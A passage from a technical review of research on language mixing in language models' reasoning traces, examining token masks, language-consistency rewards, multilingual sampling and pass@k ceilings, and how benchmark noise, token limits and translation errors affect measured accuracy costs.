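Restricting the trace to Latin or Han (Chinese) characters raised accuracy on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese prompts, by as much as 110% in relative terms. Restricting it to the prompt's own script could lower accuracy sharply. In one comparison, accuracy on Hindi puzzles fell from 35% without a mask to 5% when the model had to reason in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. The same restriction hardly affected accuracy on Chinese puzzles, which was 66% without a mask and 65% with only Han characters allowed.

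These results fit poorly with the search explanation, which predicts lower accuracy when a model can't mix languages. Without restrictions, a 70-billion-parameter distilled R1 model responded to Arabic prompts with traces containing Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. If access to several languages were valuable in itself, restricting output to Latin script should have hurt performance on such prompts, but Wang and colleagues found that it helped. However, a model limited to Latin script can still mix English with French or Spanish, and truth-teller puzzles may allow less variety of method than mathematics does.

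Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the tokens they would predict. The mix of scripts in those predictions closely matched the mix in the written traces, with a consistent bias towards Latin. This fits the idea that a Latin-only mask helps by moving the text towards the script the model already favours internally, but the correlation doesn't show that internal processing in Latin script caused the higher accuracy.

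The improvements show that a hard restriction does not inherently lower accuracy. But the mask may have side effects. Accuracy differed from accuracy with no mask even when the mask allowed Latin, Han and the prompt's script, which together should cover almost everything the models would have written. The difference could be sampling noise or an effect of the masking procedure. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis focuses on traces that reach a final answer. If they scored the masked runs that way, their accuracy figures would leave out any cases where the mask made a model reason endlessly.

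### Do mixed responses earn more reward?

Two groups compared the rewards that mixed and monolingual responses earned during reinforcement learning, and they reached opposite conclusions.

Li and colleagues found that mixed responses usually scored above their group's average at successive checkpoints of a small model, Tina-Open-RS1. But their reported group averages match the average over all responses at each checkpoint, so they seem to have pooled responses to different problems, which GRPO doesn't do. If the model mixed languages more on easier problems, mixed responses would score above the pooled average even if mixing made no difference on any problem.

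Monolingual responses also scored higher as training went on, so the model wasn't only learning to mix languages.

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, all in English and with no language reward. Its average accuracy on such puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. They then compared the answer rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally earned less, so they concluded that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and that developers should penalise it.

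This is a correlation in one small model on one kind of puzzle, and another result from the same analysis shows how little such correlations can establish. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than those without it, while responses containing "reevaluate" scored lower, though the hyphen itself is unlikely to affect reasoning. Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated spelling almost never appeared, so its score may rest on very few responses. The score for foreign words could have the same problem, or these words could appear mostly in traces where the model was already struggling, as happens with some of QwQ's full switches into English.

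Chinese words also became more frequent over the first 1,800 steps of training. If they lowered the reward, training should have made them rarer. Longer responses may explain part of the increase, since average length grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps, leaving more room for stray Chinese words. Xie and colleagues suggest that some Chinese tokens might produce internal states that are "favorable" under their training scheme, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that mixing is harmful.

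They didn't train a second model with the penalty they recommend. The closest intervention on the same kind of puzzle is the Han-only mask, which changed accuracy on Chinese prompts by only one point. For those prompts at least, language mixing seems to have had little effect on accuracy.

### Is mixing strategic?

Li and colleagues describe language mixing as a deliberate strategy for complex reasoning. To support this, they added useful language switches as well as removing switches. To decide where to intervene, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes another model's internal activations as input.

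They needed examples of good and bad switches to train it. At a chosen position in a trace, they generated one complete response with a switch and one without. They labelled the switch beneficial if only the response with it was correct, harmful if only the response without it was correct, and neutral if both were correct or both were wrong. They used the model's natural switches and added artificial ones where English and Chinese were both likely. Their measure of this is close to 1 when the two languages split nearly all the probability evenly. If each language had a probability of 0.45, the measure would be 0.9, and if each had 0.05, it would be 0.1.

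The probe takes activations from five of the model's layers, along with the direction of the switch, whether the switch is natural, and the measure of uncertainty between the languages. While the model writes, the mask blocks any natural switch that the probe rates as harmful. Where the model is uncertain but doesn't switch, the program forces a switch if the probe rates it as beneficial.

Accuracy rose by 1.62 ± 1.01 points over free decoding on MATH500 and by 2.92 ± 2.12 on Gaokao Cloze (± standard deviation over five random train-test splits). Two-thirds of the interventions on Gaokao Cloze favoured English, so the probe wasn't just reproducing the Chinese-only rule that had already worked there.

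That is the study's best evidence that well-chosen mixing can help, but the gains are small. Each test set held about a fifth of the problems, or roughly 100 from MATH500 and 24 from Gaokao Cloze, so the average gain was fewer than two problems on MATH500 and less than one on Gaokao Cloze. The five test sets also came from the same pool of problems, so they aren't independent replications.

These gains don't match the probe's score for its individual decisions. The probe earns +1 for blocking a harmful switch or forcing a beneficial one, −1 for blocking a beneficial switch or forcing a harmful one, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues convert the average score into an expected accuracy gain by assuming about eight possible switches per question. On Gaokao Cloze, the average of 0.00014 implies a gain of about 0.1 points, but they observed 2.92. On MATH500, the average of 0.0056 implies 4.5 points,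 but they observed 1.62. A probe trained on MATH500 scored slightly below zero on Gaokao Cloze but still raised accuracy by 2.12 points. Chance may explain much of this, or the interventions may help for reasons mostly unrelated to picking the right switches.

Testing the second possibility would require a control in which the program blocks and forces the same number of switches at random positions. The comparison with free decoding can't separate the effect of good choices from the effect of disturbing the trace. Tests on AIME 2024 don't resolve this either, because a probe trained on Gaokao Cloze raised accuracy by 3.33 points, or one problem out of 30, and a probe trained on MATH500 didn't raise it.

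Of the 2,670 switches labelled for Gaokao Cloze, about 76% were neutral, 14% beneficial and 10% harmful. Many of the switches were artificial, so these shares don't exactly describe the model's natural behaviour. But they suggest that most switches don't affect the answer, and that the benefits and harms of the rest nearly cancel out.

Calling the switching "strategic" also implies that the model tends to switch where switching helps, which evidence of benefit alone does not show. On Gaokao Cloze, the model kept switching into English even though this lowered its accuracy, and Li and colleagues concede that its built-in strategy is "suboptimal". They found that it mixed languages more in longer responses, which tend to belong to harder problems, but a model that gets confused would show the same pattern. A general preference for English, learned because English usually works, would explain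 both the gain on MATH500 and the loss on Gaokao Cloze, even if the model could not tell when switching helps.

Their stated limitations cover most of these doubts. They acknowledge that the hard constraint itself may have had an effect, and that they tested only one model for the interventions, one pair of languages and mathematics. The evidence supports the narrower claim that QwQ-32B-Preview, as trained, solves some problems posed in Chinese more reliably when it can use English.

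### Steering a trace with its first sentence

A model can also be nudged into a language without blocking any tokens. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) inserted a sentence directly after the marker that opens the model's reasoning. The sentence was "By request, I will start thinking in" followed by the name of the language, all translated into that language. The model then continued the trace with no restrictions on what it wrote.

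They compared this with an ordinary instruction to think in the specified language. They tested four distilled DeepSeek models and two Skywork-OR1 models on 370 questions in 11 languages, drawn from two years of AIME, from GPQA and from MGSM. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the result with the instruction alone, then with the inserted sentence. A trace matches if a language detector identifies its language as the one requested.

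| Model | AIME matching | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 49.0 → 86.6 | 4.8 → 2.7 | 10.5 → 6.9 | 28.6 → 21.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5 → 90.7 | 17.4 → 8.3 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 50.5 → 48.9 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 40.9 → 95.9 | 27.2 → 14.4 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 68.1 → 63.9 |
| DeepSeek 32B | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 70.2 → 71.7 |
| Skywork 7B | 27.6 → 84.1 | 31.2 → 17.2 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 57.3 → 51.7 |
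| Skywork 32B | 32.9 → 95.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 75.4 → 71.9 |

Accuracy fell in 17 of the 18 comparisons. The exception was the 32B DeepSeek model on MGSM, where 94.0% of traces already matched, so the sentence had little to change. The loss was larger on AIME than on MGSM's grade-school problems for every model except the smallest, which solved so few AIME problems that it had little accuracy to lose.

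Qi and colleagues report that the loss shrinks as models get larger, and their AIME results give this some support when the loss is measured as a share of the starting score. Both 32B models lost about a third of their score, while the smaller ones lost 44% to 52%. In percentage points, the loss mostly doesn't shrink with size. On AIME, the 32B DeepSeek model lost 8.5 points and the 1.5B model lost 2.1. On GPQA, the larger Skywork model lost more than the smaller one by either measure.

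Without the inserted sentence, the 32B DeepSeek model usually reasoned in Russian when asked to, but when asked for French, it reasoned almost entirely in English on AIME. When asked for Japanese, it mostly wrote Chinese. Nearly all the mismatched traces were in English or Chinese, so the sentence mainly switched the model away from its two strongest languages. The capacity explanation would predict a loss of accuracy from that switch. Qi and colleagues also found that reasoning in English gave higher accuracy even when the question was in another language.

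The averages cover more than answering users in their own language. For the 32B model on AIME, they match the averages over all combinations of question language and requested reasoning language, such as Thai questions with a request to reason in Swahili. They also include English and Chinese reasoning, where the sentence changes little. The loss for a French speaker who wants a French trace could be larger or smaller than the average.

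Qi and colleagues tested whether a small amount of fine-tuning would help. They trained the 7B DeepSeek model on R1's solutions to mathematics problems, which GPT-4o-mini had translated into Japanese, Thai or Telugu. With 100 examples, language matching rose to nearly 100% in Thai and Telugu and to around 80% in Japanese, but accuracy fell on every benchmark. With 250 examples, accuracy recovered slightly but remained well below that of the original model, and matching slipped in several cases.

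The model therefore learned to write in a language much faster than it learned to reason well in it. This is evidence that accuracy does not drop only because the instruction is unfamiliar, since a few examples would fix that. But fine-tuning on 250 translated solutions gives the model far less practice than a reinforcement learning run, and it never rewards the model for producing correct Thai reasoning of its own.

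### From a block to a training reward

None of these studies applied a mask and a language-consistency reward to the same model, so there is no direct comparison of the two accuracy losses. There is good reason to expect the mask to reduce accuracy more than the reward does.

A mask doesn't affect the choices a model makes before the point where it would switch languages. Suppose a model begins its Chinese traces with opening A half the time and opening B the other half, and later switches to English in 90% of the traces that begin with A but only 10% of those that begin with B. Without a mask, one in ten of the traces it completes in Chinese begins with A (0.05 out of 0.50). Masking English makes the model complete every trace in Chinese, so half of the completed Chinese traces now begin with A.

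Suppose forced traces that begin with A are right 50% of the time and Chinese traces that begin with B are right 80% of the time. The mask then gives an accuracy of 65%, while the model's own all-Chinese traces would be right 77% of the time. A language-consistency reward reinforces those all-Chinese traces, so training would make opening B more common and could bring accuracy close to 80% even if the model never got better at reasoning in Chinese. Always taking the most probable token, as Li's group did, doesn't avoid the problem, because that method doesn't look ahead either.

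The mask also produces text that the model would rarely write. When QwQ-32B-Preview is about to write "undefined", the best Chinese alternative may have a very low probability. The model must then continue from that unlikely phrase, and English may again be the most likely continuation a few words later. Each forced choice moves the trace further from the text on which the model learned to reason. A model trained with the reward generates text without a mask, and it has already learned from many training traces to do without English.

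Supplying only an opening sentence in the target language is a milder intervention, because the model selects every later token itself. But the model has still had little training in reasoning in that language. Sustained training in the language can help, and *GRPO Beyond English* found accuracy gaps of only a few points afterward.

A reward could still reduce accuracy more than a mask does. A mask leaves the weights unchanged and can't affect a response that would have stayed in Chinese anyway, while a reward changes the weights used for every problem. It can reinforce wrong answers in the target language or interfere with learning in general. Zhang and colleagues measured an 18.3-point loss when they trained with their strict reward.

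A small accuracy loss under a mask is therefore more informative than a large one for a developer deciding whether to add a reward. If a model does as well with English blocked, as it did on the Chinese puzzles and Gaokao Cloze, it can already reason adequately in the target language, and there is no obvious skill that a reward would remove. If accuracy collapses, as it did for Hindi, the model currently depends on another language, but the result doesn't show how much training would reduce that dependence.

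Researchers could measure how much of the accuracy loss came from lack of practice by applying the same mask to successive checkpoints of two training runs, one with a language-consistency reward and one without. In the rewarded run, the mask should soon stop making any difference, because the model no longer writes English even without it. Researchers could then compare the model's accuracy at that point with the original model's masked accuracy.

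## Sampling several languages to test the search explanation

Researchers can use a mask or an inserted sentence to measure how well a model reasons when it has to use one language. According to the search explanation, this restriction also prevents the model from solving some problems at all. To test this claim, researchers have to sample many answers to each problem and count the problems the model solves at least once.

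### Pass@k and overlapping sets

Pass@k can distinguish a model that can't solve a problem from one that rarely finds the right reasoning path, but only if k is large enough. If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, its pass@8 is about 0.15, while its pass@128 is 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 0.92.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing n samples, where n is larger than k, and counting the c correct ones:

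$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples drawn from the n include no correct answer. The experiments in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) used 256 samples per question and capped k at 128 to keep the estimate from being too noisy.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR in this way. The base models could already produce the trained models' correct reasoning paths, and could also solve some problems that the trained models could not. RLVR can therefore narrow the range of problems a model can solve even without a language reward.

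Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems when it reasons in English and 60 when it reasons in Thai. The accuracy it loses by keeping to Thai depends on how many problems it can solve in both languages.

| Solved in both languages | Solved in at least one | Lost by keeping to one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 36 | 84 | 24 |
| 20 | 100 | 40 |

If success in one language were independent of success in the other, the expected overlap would be 36. The real overlap is probably higher, because a hard problem tends to be hard in any language.

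These losses are reductions in the ceiling, which is the score of a model that tries both languages and always keeps a correct answer if either produces one. A model that picks a language at random and answers once solves 60 problems on average in every row, so restricting it to Thai does not lower its average score. The search explanation can account for a drop in pass@1 only if the model tends to pick the language in which it can solve each problem, or if using several languages helps it learn during training.

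The second route is plausible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that RLVR has no successful trace to reinforce when a problem has no correct rollout. In the middle row, a model that samples both languages can find a correct rollout for 84 problems instead of 60. It might then learn to solve the additional 24 reliably, perhaps in a single language.

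*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes a similar loss involving Python code instead of a second human language. Qwen2.5-Math models at first wrote some solutions with code and others in prose, but during RLVR they switched almost entirely to prose. Accuracy rose on AIME and MATH500, where prose had worked better from the start, but fell on the Minerva benchmark, where code had initially worked better. The paper offers the switch as a hypothesis for the drop but does not test it separately.

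### How high the ceilings are

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, measured these ceilings for three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model the GPQA and MGSM questions in 17 languages. As controls, they repeated each English question with different random seeds or used English paraphrases.

On GPQA, the accuracy ceiling with one answer per language was about 90%, compared with about 45% accuracy for a single answer. On MGSM, the figure rose from about 90% to nearly 100%. The multilingual ceiling on GPQA was roughly 8 to 10 points higher than the ceilings from asking each question 17 times in English, either repeated or paraphrased.

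The table gives GPQA results for four answers, averaged over random choices of languages or English runs. "Vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer.

| Model | One answer, average over languages | Ceiling, repeated English | Ceiling, paraphrased English | Ceiling, four languages | Vote, repeated English | Vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.5 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 53.6 | 51.7 |
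| Llama-3.1-70B | 36.9 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 70.2 | 49.8 | 48.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.0 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 75.5 | 62.9 | 60.0 |

With four answers, the multilingual lead over the better English control was only 1.2 to 3.3 points. Voting across languages recovered 36% to 42% of the gap between the average single answer and the multilingual ceiling, but voting over repeated English answers did better, so voting recovered none of the multilingual advantage. Adding more languages made voting worse, because often only a few of them led to the right answer.

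Letting the model judge its own answers didn't solve this. Qwen chose its English answer 42.3% of the time when that answer was right and 39.3% when it was wrong. Under this method, only the distilled R1 model did better with several languages than with English.

A more basic problem with the GPQA ceilings is that a model could exceed 90% by guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so four random guesses include the right answer 68% of the time, and 17 guesses do so more than 99% of the time. Changing the language may only make the guesses more varied, while a model that sees the same English question again tends to repeat its mistake. MGSM has no options to guess from, but the models already solved most of it with one answer.

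*When Languages Disagree* (2026) argues that disagreements between languages carry useful signals, not just noise, and reports that the ceiling rises steadily as languages are added. Its benchmarks are also multiple choice, so random guessing would raise the ceiling too.

*ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, avoids this problem by using mathematics problems that require a written answer. It kept every question in English and changed only the language of the reasoning, by inserting an opening phrase. Each Qwen3 model answered each question 12 times with English reasoning and once with reasoning in each of 12 other languages. The table gives pass@12 for English, then for the other languages together. OlymMATH is a set of 100 olympiad-style problems.

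| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | OlymMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.6 → 93.4 | 33.3 → 30.0 | 19 → 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.6 → 93.4 | 26.7 → 33.3 | 20 → 24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.0 → 95.4 | 33.3 → 40.0 | 25 → 31 |

The other languages gave a higher pass@12 in eight of the nine comparisons, even though their average accuracy was lower in eight of the nine. The search explanation predicts this pattern, and this is the best evidence for it from sampling alone. However, the differences are small, amounting to one or two problems on AIME.

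The length limit may explain part of the gain. The models had to finish within 4,096 tokens, and English traces averaged more than 4,000 on AIME and OlymMATH, so most must have hit the limit. Traces in the other languages were shorter on average, which may have let a few more reach an answer. Between a quarter and a half of those traces failed to use the requested language, so the second figure in each pair comes from a mix of languages that probably included English.

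### Variety without right answers

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) measures how much the reasoning language changes the variety of a model's answers. Xu and Zhang gave four models questions with no right answer. For each question, they collected 15 English answers, reached by reasoning in different languages, and counted how many were functionally distinct.

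When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, 28.6% of its answers were distinct. The average for the 14 other languages, used one at a time, was 36.0%, and Hebrew was highest at 41.3%. Using a different language for each answer gave 43.7%. Across both benchmarks and all four models, mixing languages beat the best single language in five of eight comparisons. When Xu and Zhang increased the number of samples to 200, the advantage of mixing languages kept growing compared with the four single languages they tried.

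These results complicate the idea that reasoning in one language narrows the search. Qwen3-8B could have gotten most of its gain over English from Hebrew alone, so a reward for Hebrew reasoning might leave the model with more variety than a reward for English. But a more varied model may not solve more problems, and these questions can't be used to test whether it would.

### Using several languages in training

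In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether sampling several languages helps a model learn. Their method, polyGRPO, changes how GRPO collects rollouts. For each question, it samples one rollout with no language specified and four in languages drawn at random from a set of ten. The reward depends on the answer and the format, not the language.

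Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct were trained on about 18,000 mathematics examples, made up of English questions and their translations into nine languages. The baseline was GRPO on the same data with English responses only. The table gives accuracy averaged over each benchmark's languages. X-CSQA tests common sense.

| Benchmark | Qwen, GRPO | Qwen, polyGRPO | Llama, GRPO | Llama, polyGRPO |
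|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 73.0 | 75.9 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| MATH500 | 63.2 | 64.9 | 24.4 | 26.7 |
| PolyMath, medium level | 23.4 | 25.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| X-CSQA | 57.1 | 60.5 | 53.4 | 53.6 |

The average gain over GRPO was 2.5 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. The search explanation predicts this gain, but the capacity explanation doesn't, because the baseline was already using English, probably its strongest language.

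The controls are too weak to confirm or rule out the search explanation. Wu and colleagues don't say how many rollouts the GRPO baseline used, and the number of rollouts affected polyGRPO's scores. With four rollouts instead of five, its MGSM score fell from 75.9 to 73.5 for the 7B Qwen model, almost level with GRPO. For a 3B model it fell from 64.7 to 59.4, below GRPO's 61.7.

The polyGRPO experiments also lack a baseline with paraphrased English prompts or a higher sampling temperature, either of which could add variety without adding languages. The prompts in polyGRPO differ from one another, and the policy's entropy (how unpredictable its next token is) started much higher than under GRPO. Changing only the sampling temperature changed accuracy by several points in Park and colleagues' Ukrainian runs.

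Results for a 1.5B model suggest that the method can be unstable. The model scored 51.0 on MGSM with the usual ten languages and 48.7 with fifteen, compared with 47.2 for GRPO. With three random sets of five, it scored 47.6, 44.0 and 15.6. Adding languages doesn't reliably help, and a poor choice of languages can lower accuracy sharply.

Wu and colleagues also left the language free in all five rollouts, which is close to ordinary RLVR. If access to several languages helps, this should beat English-only training. The 3B model did score higher than with English only, 64.9 to 61.7, but the 7B model scored lower, 70.4 to 73.0.

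A model that is free to choose its language may settle on one. Before training, the 7B model answered Thai training questions in Chinese 59% of the time and in Thai 41% when it could choose. By the third pass through the data under polyGRPO, it answered 99.7% of them in English, so any benefit from searching in several languages must have come mostly early in training.

*ExpLang* reports a similar experiment with a reward that encourages variety more directly. During the first quarter of training, Qwen3-4B received a bonus for using languages that were rare among its rollouts. After that, the bonus was for languages in which it had answered correctly, and the model gradually returned to English. Its final pass@k on OlymMATH was 53%, compared with 44% and 48% for two models trained with English reasoning. On AIME, it was 53.3%, compared with 43.3% for both.

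Average accuracy improved much less. The model trained with several languages scored 24.2% on OlymMATH and 31.9% on AIME, about a point above the better English-only model on each benchmark. So even if a wider search lets a model solve more problems, a user who asks for one answer may notice little difference.

### A reward compared with a prefix

Because polyGRPO ends in English, the 7B model answered only 9.6% of MGSM questions in the language of the question. Wu and colleagues tried two ways to raise that share. The simpler one started the response with a prefix at test time, such as "D'accord," for French, and let the model continue. The other changed training so that every prompt specified a language and a response earned an extra reward of 1 if it matched the prompt's language.

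The table gives MGSM results in percentages. The low-resource languages are Thai, Telugu, Bengali and Swahili, and the high-resource group leaves out English.

| Model and test condition | Language consistency | Accuracy, all languages | High-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, free | 17.8 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 56.6 |
| GRPO, prefix | 99.7 | 72.4 | 82.4 | 52.7 |
| polyGRPO, free | 9.6 | 75.9 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
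| polyGRPO, prefix | 99.1 | 74.3 | 83.7 | 55.7 |
| Reward variant, free | 52.3 | 74.4 | 83.4 | 56.0 |
| Reward variant, language specified | 99.1 | 66.0 | 78.1 | 42.3 |

The prefix lowered polyGRPO's accuracy by 1.6 points, which was still above plain GRPO's. The reward variant, when told which language to use, scored 9.9 points below unrestricted polyGRPO overall and 16.4 points below it in the low-resource languages. In Telugu, the reward variant scored 12.8%, compared with 42.8% for unrestricted polyGRPO and 38.4% for the prefixed model.

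The prefixed model could reason in Telugu, and it had no more access to other languages at test time than the reward variant did. Neither confinement to Telugu nor an inherent inability to reason in it can therefore explain the reward variant's score of 12.8%. The reward may instead have harmed the model during training, by narrowing its search or interfering with what it learned.

But the variant's other scores suggest that much of the loss came from the test prompt. When the variant could reason in any language, its accuracy was 74.4%, only 1.5 points below polyGRPO. On English questions it reasoned in English under both prompts, yet specifying the language lowered its accuracy from 93.6% to 87.6%. On Chinese questions, it reasoned in Chinese 98.8% of the time without being told to, yet specifying the language lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 76.0%. A change of language can't account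 for either drop. The size of the drops is odd, since the variant had trained on prompts that specified a language.

In Thai and Chinese, the variant almost always kept to the question's language without being told to. It scored about the same as the prefixed polyGRPO model, with 79.6% against 79.2% in Thai and 85.6% against 85.2% in Chinese. In these two languages, at least, training with the reward seems to have reduced accuracy very little.

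Wu and colleagues could have separated the two causes by applying the prefix to the reward variant. A score near 74% would suggest that the instruction was the cause, and one near 66% would suggest that training had weakened reasoning in the target languages. They call their work on the reward preliminary. In their two tables, the prefixed model and the instructed variant have identical consistency scores in all 11 languages, which may be a copying error.

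The loss from the prefix was small, but it may be larger on harder problems. Qi and colleagues' inserted sentence did much less harm on MGSM than on AIME. In *ExpLang*, making the final model reason in a language other than English lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points on MATH500 and 9.5 on OlymMATH, averaged over 12 languages. When the researchers kept rewarding variety until the end of training, these gaps shrank to 0.5 and 6.4 points. That fits the capacity explanation, since the model had more practice in the other languages, although its unrestricted accuracy was also lower.

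### The missing comparison

Huang and colleagues' pass@6 scores are the closest to a direct test, but they are weak evidence about the value of searching in several languages, because each problem got only six attempts and the unrestricted models reasoned mostly in English.

No published study appears to have measured pass@k at large k for the same model trained with and without the language-consistency reward, so the search explanation has not been tested directly. The test would need a model that keeps mixing languages when trained without the reward, because a model that drifts entirely into English would not be searching more widely.

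Researchers could train that model with and without the reward, draw 256 samples per problem from each version, and compare pass@k up to 128. They would also need to record the language of every correct trace. If the search explanation is right, the version trained without the reward will use another language or a mixture on the problems that only it solves. A third version, rewarded for using only the model's strongest language, would help rule out weak reasoning in the target language as the cause.

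## How measurement choices change the size of the cost

Drawing hundreds of samples per problem would also make ordinary accuracy scores more reliable. Many reasoning benchmarks are so small that a single pass gives only a rough estimate. An AIME test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of one pass is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

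or 8.4 points. For the difference between two such models with independent scores, it is about 11.8 points. A language reward could lower AIME accuracy by ten points and still appear to cost nothing in a test like this.

MATH500 is much less noisy. Li and colleagues measured a 5.6-point drop when they blocked English, and the standard error of that drop is only about 2.1 points, even if the two passes are treated as independent.

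### Sampling, problems and training seeds

Part of the 8.4-point error comes from sampling, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. The rest comes from the choice of problems, because another 30 might have suited the model better or worse. With n problems, k answers to each and a probability p_i of solving problem i, the squared standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{mean of } p_i(1-p_i)}{nk} + \frac{\text{variance of } p_i}{n}$$

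Suppose a model always solves 15 of the 30 problems, never solves 3, and solves the other 12 half the time. Its accuracy is 70%. With one answer per problem, the standard error is 5.8 points from sampling and 6.1 points from the choice of problems. With 64 answers per problem, the sampling error falls to 0.7 points, but the error from the choice of problems stays at 6.1.

When two models are tested on the same problems, much of the error from the choice of problems cancels in the comparison, since an unusually hard set lowers both scores. But a language reward may reduce accuracy more on some problems than on others, and only a larger test reduces the uncertainty from that variation.

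Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points and recommend averaging at least ten runs. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because a score on 30 independently answered problems can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024 with 32 answers per problem.

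DeepSeek's AIME result is therefore hard to judge without the number of answers sampled per problem. With 64 answers, sampling noise would be around a point, but with only one, the noise could hide a large loss. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that running the same 7B distilled model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 6 points. DeepSeek presumably tested both versions on the same machines, but hardware differences make it risky to compare scores from separate papers.

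Testing the same trained model repeatedly doesn't measure how much the result would change if researchers trained it again. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used reinforcement learning for coding, the standard deviation across three training seeds was mostly 0.5 points or less for a 32B model and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7B model. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3B model to answer questions with a search tool. Across five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for the model's average score and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test set of 125 questions.

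Occasional failed runs may be a bigger problem than this ordinary variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35B Qwen model on Greek reasoning three times. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, although three runs are too few to estimate it well. This was supervised fine-tuning, which *SD-Search* describes as generally more stable than reinforcement learning.

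The number of runs needed to detect a three-point cost depends on which of these standard deviations applies. For a 90% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 3 runs with the reward and 3 without if the standard deviation is 1 point, or about 45 of each if it is 4.4 points. The 8.4-point Ukrainian loss that Park and colleagues measured is about six times the expected noise in a difference between two runs at the lower standard deviation, but only 1.4 times at the higher one. Their three ways of discouraging English gave similar losses, so a single failed run is unlikely to explain the Ukrainian result.

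### Token limits

A limit on response length can make reasoning in some languages look worse than it is. The three model families in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word in Greek as in English. At a ratio of 2.4, a 16,384-token limit allows about as much reasoning in Greek as a 6,800-token limit does in English.

The token limit can change scores greatly. The Qwen model that the Greek researchers started from scored 20.8% on their Greek test with a limit of 1,536 tokens, and 670 of its 1,000 responses never reached an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored 77.2%. Neither run had a language requirement, so a comparison at the lower limit could easily have produced a spurious cost or benefit of dozens of points.

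Which language a token limit favours depends on the total length of the trace as well as the tokenizer. After fine-tuning on Greek, the same model wrote much more concisely, and its median trace fell from 1,788 tokens to 586. A tight limit would therefore have favoured Greek reasoning, as it may have favoured the non-English traces in *ExpLang*. For an OpenAI model, however, the median rose from 396 tokens to 640 after Greek fine-tuning.

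Researchers can check for this problem by reporting the share of unfinished responses for each version and repeating the test with a higher limit. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* doubled the 32,768-token limit of the setup it followed because some languages may need more tokens to express the same content. But a higher limit at test time can't undo the effect of a low one during training. A trace that runs out of tokens before the answer earns no correctness reward, so GRPO may teach the model to avoid long solutions that it would have finished within the limit in English.

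### Translation and answer extraction

Translation errors usually widen the accuracy gap between English and other languages, but they mostly cancel out when two models are compared on the same questions. The translator's style can still favour one of the models.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used the same commercial model family to generate its Greek mathematics training traces and to translate most of its test problems into Greek. The test also included 250 problems translated by people. One fine-tuned model scored 2.0 points lower than the original model on the human translations (93.6% against 95.6%) but 4.6 points higher on the machine translations (95.3% against 90.7%). Fine-tuning had probably adapted the model to the kind of Greek the commercial models produce.

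A test made only of machine translations would have missed the small accuracy loss from Greek training. Including a human-translated subset is an inexpensive way to reveal this problem. Relying on machine translations is less of a concern for Park and colleagues' main comparison, because both of their models were trained on GPT-4o's translations.

Errors in answer extraction can make a correct solution count as wrong. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but the Greek researchers' scoring program converted it to 17.5. It also removed decimal commas, turning 3,5 into 35. The researchers found five correct answers marked wrong among 1,100 mathematics problems, or 0.45 percentage points. This kind of error usually makes the accuracy loss from using the target language look larger than it is. Testing the program on correct and incorrect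 answers in each language's number format would expose it.

Missing answer lines had a much larger effect. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 83.3% on Greek mathematics, compared with 92.9% for the original model, but it omitted the requested answer line on 18.2% of the problems. Among responses that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. Most of the 9.6-point loss may therefore have come from formatting, though the model may also have omitted the line more often on problems it was likely to get wrong. Later reinforcement learning reduced the share of missing answer lines across the whole Greek benchmark from 24% to 2.5%, so two versions that have both had such training should differ less in how often they omit the line.

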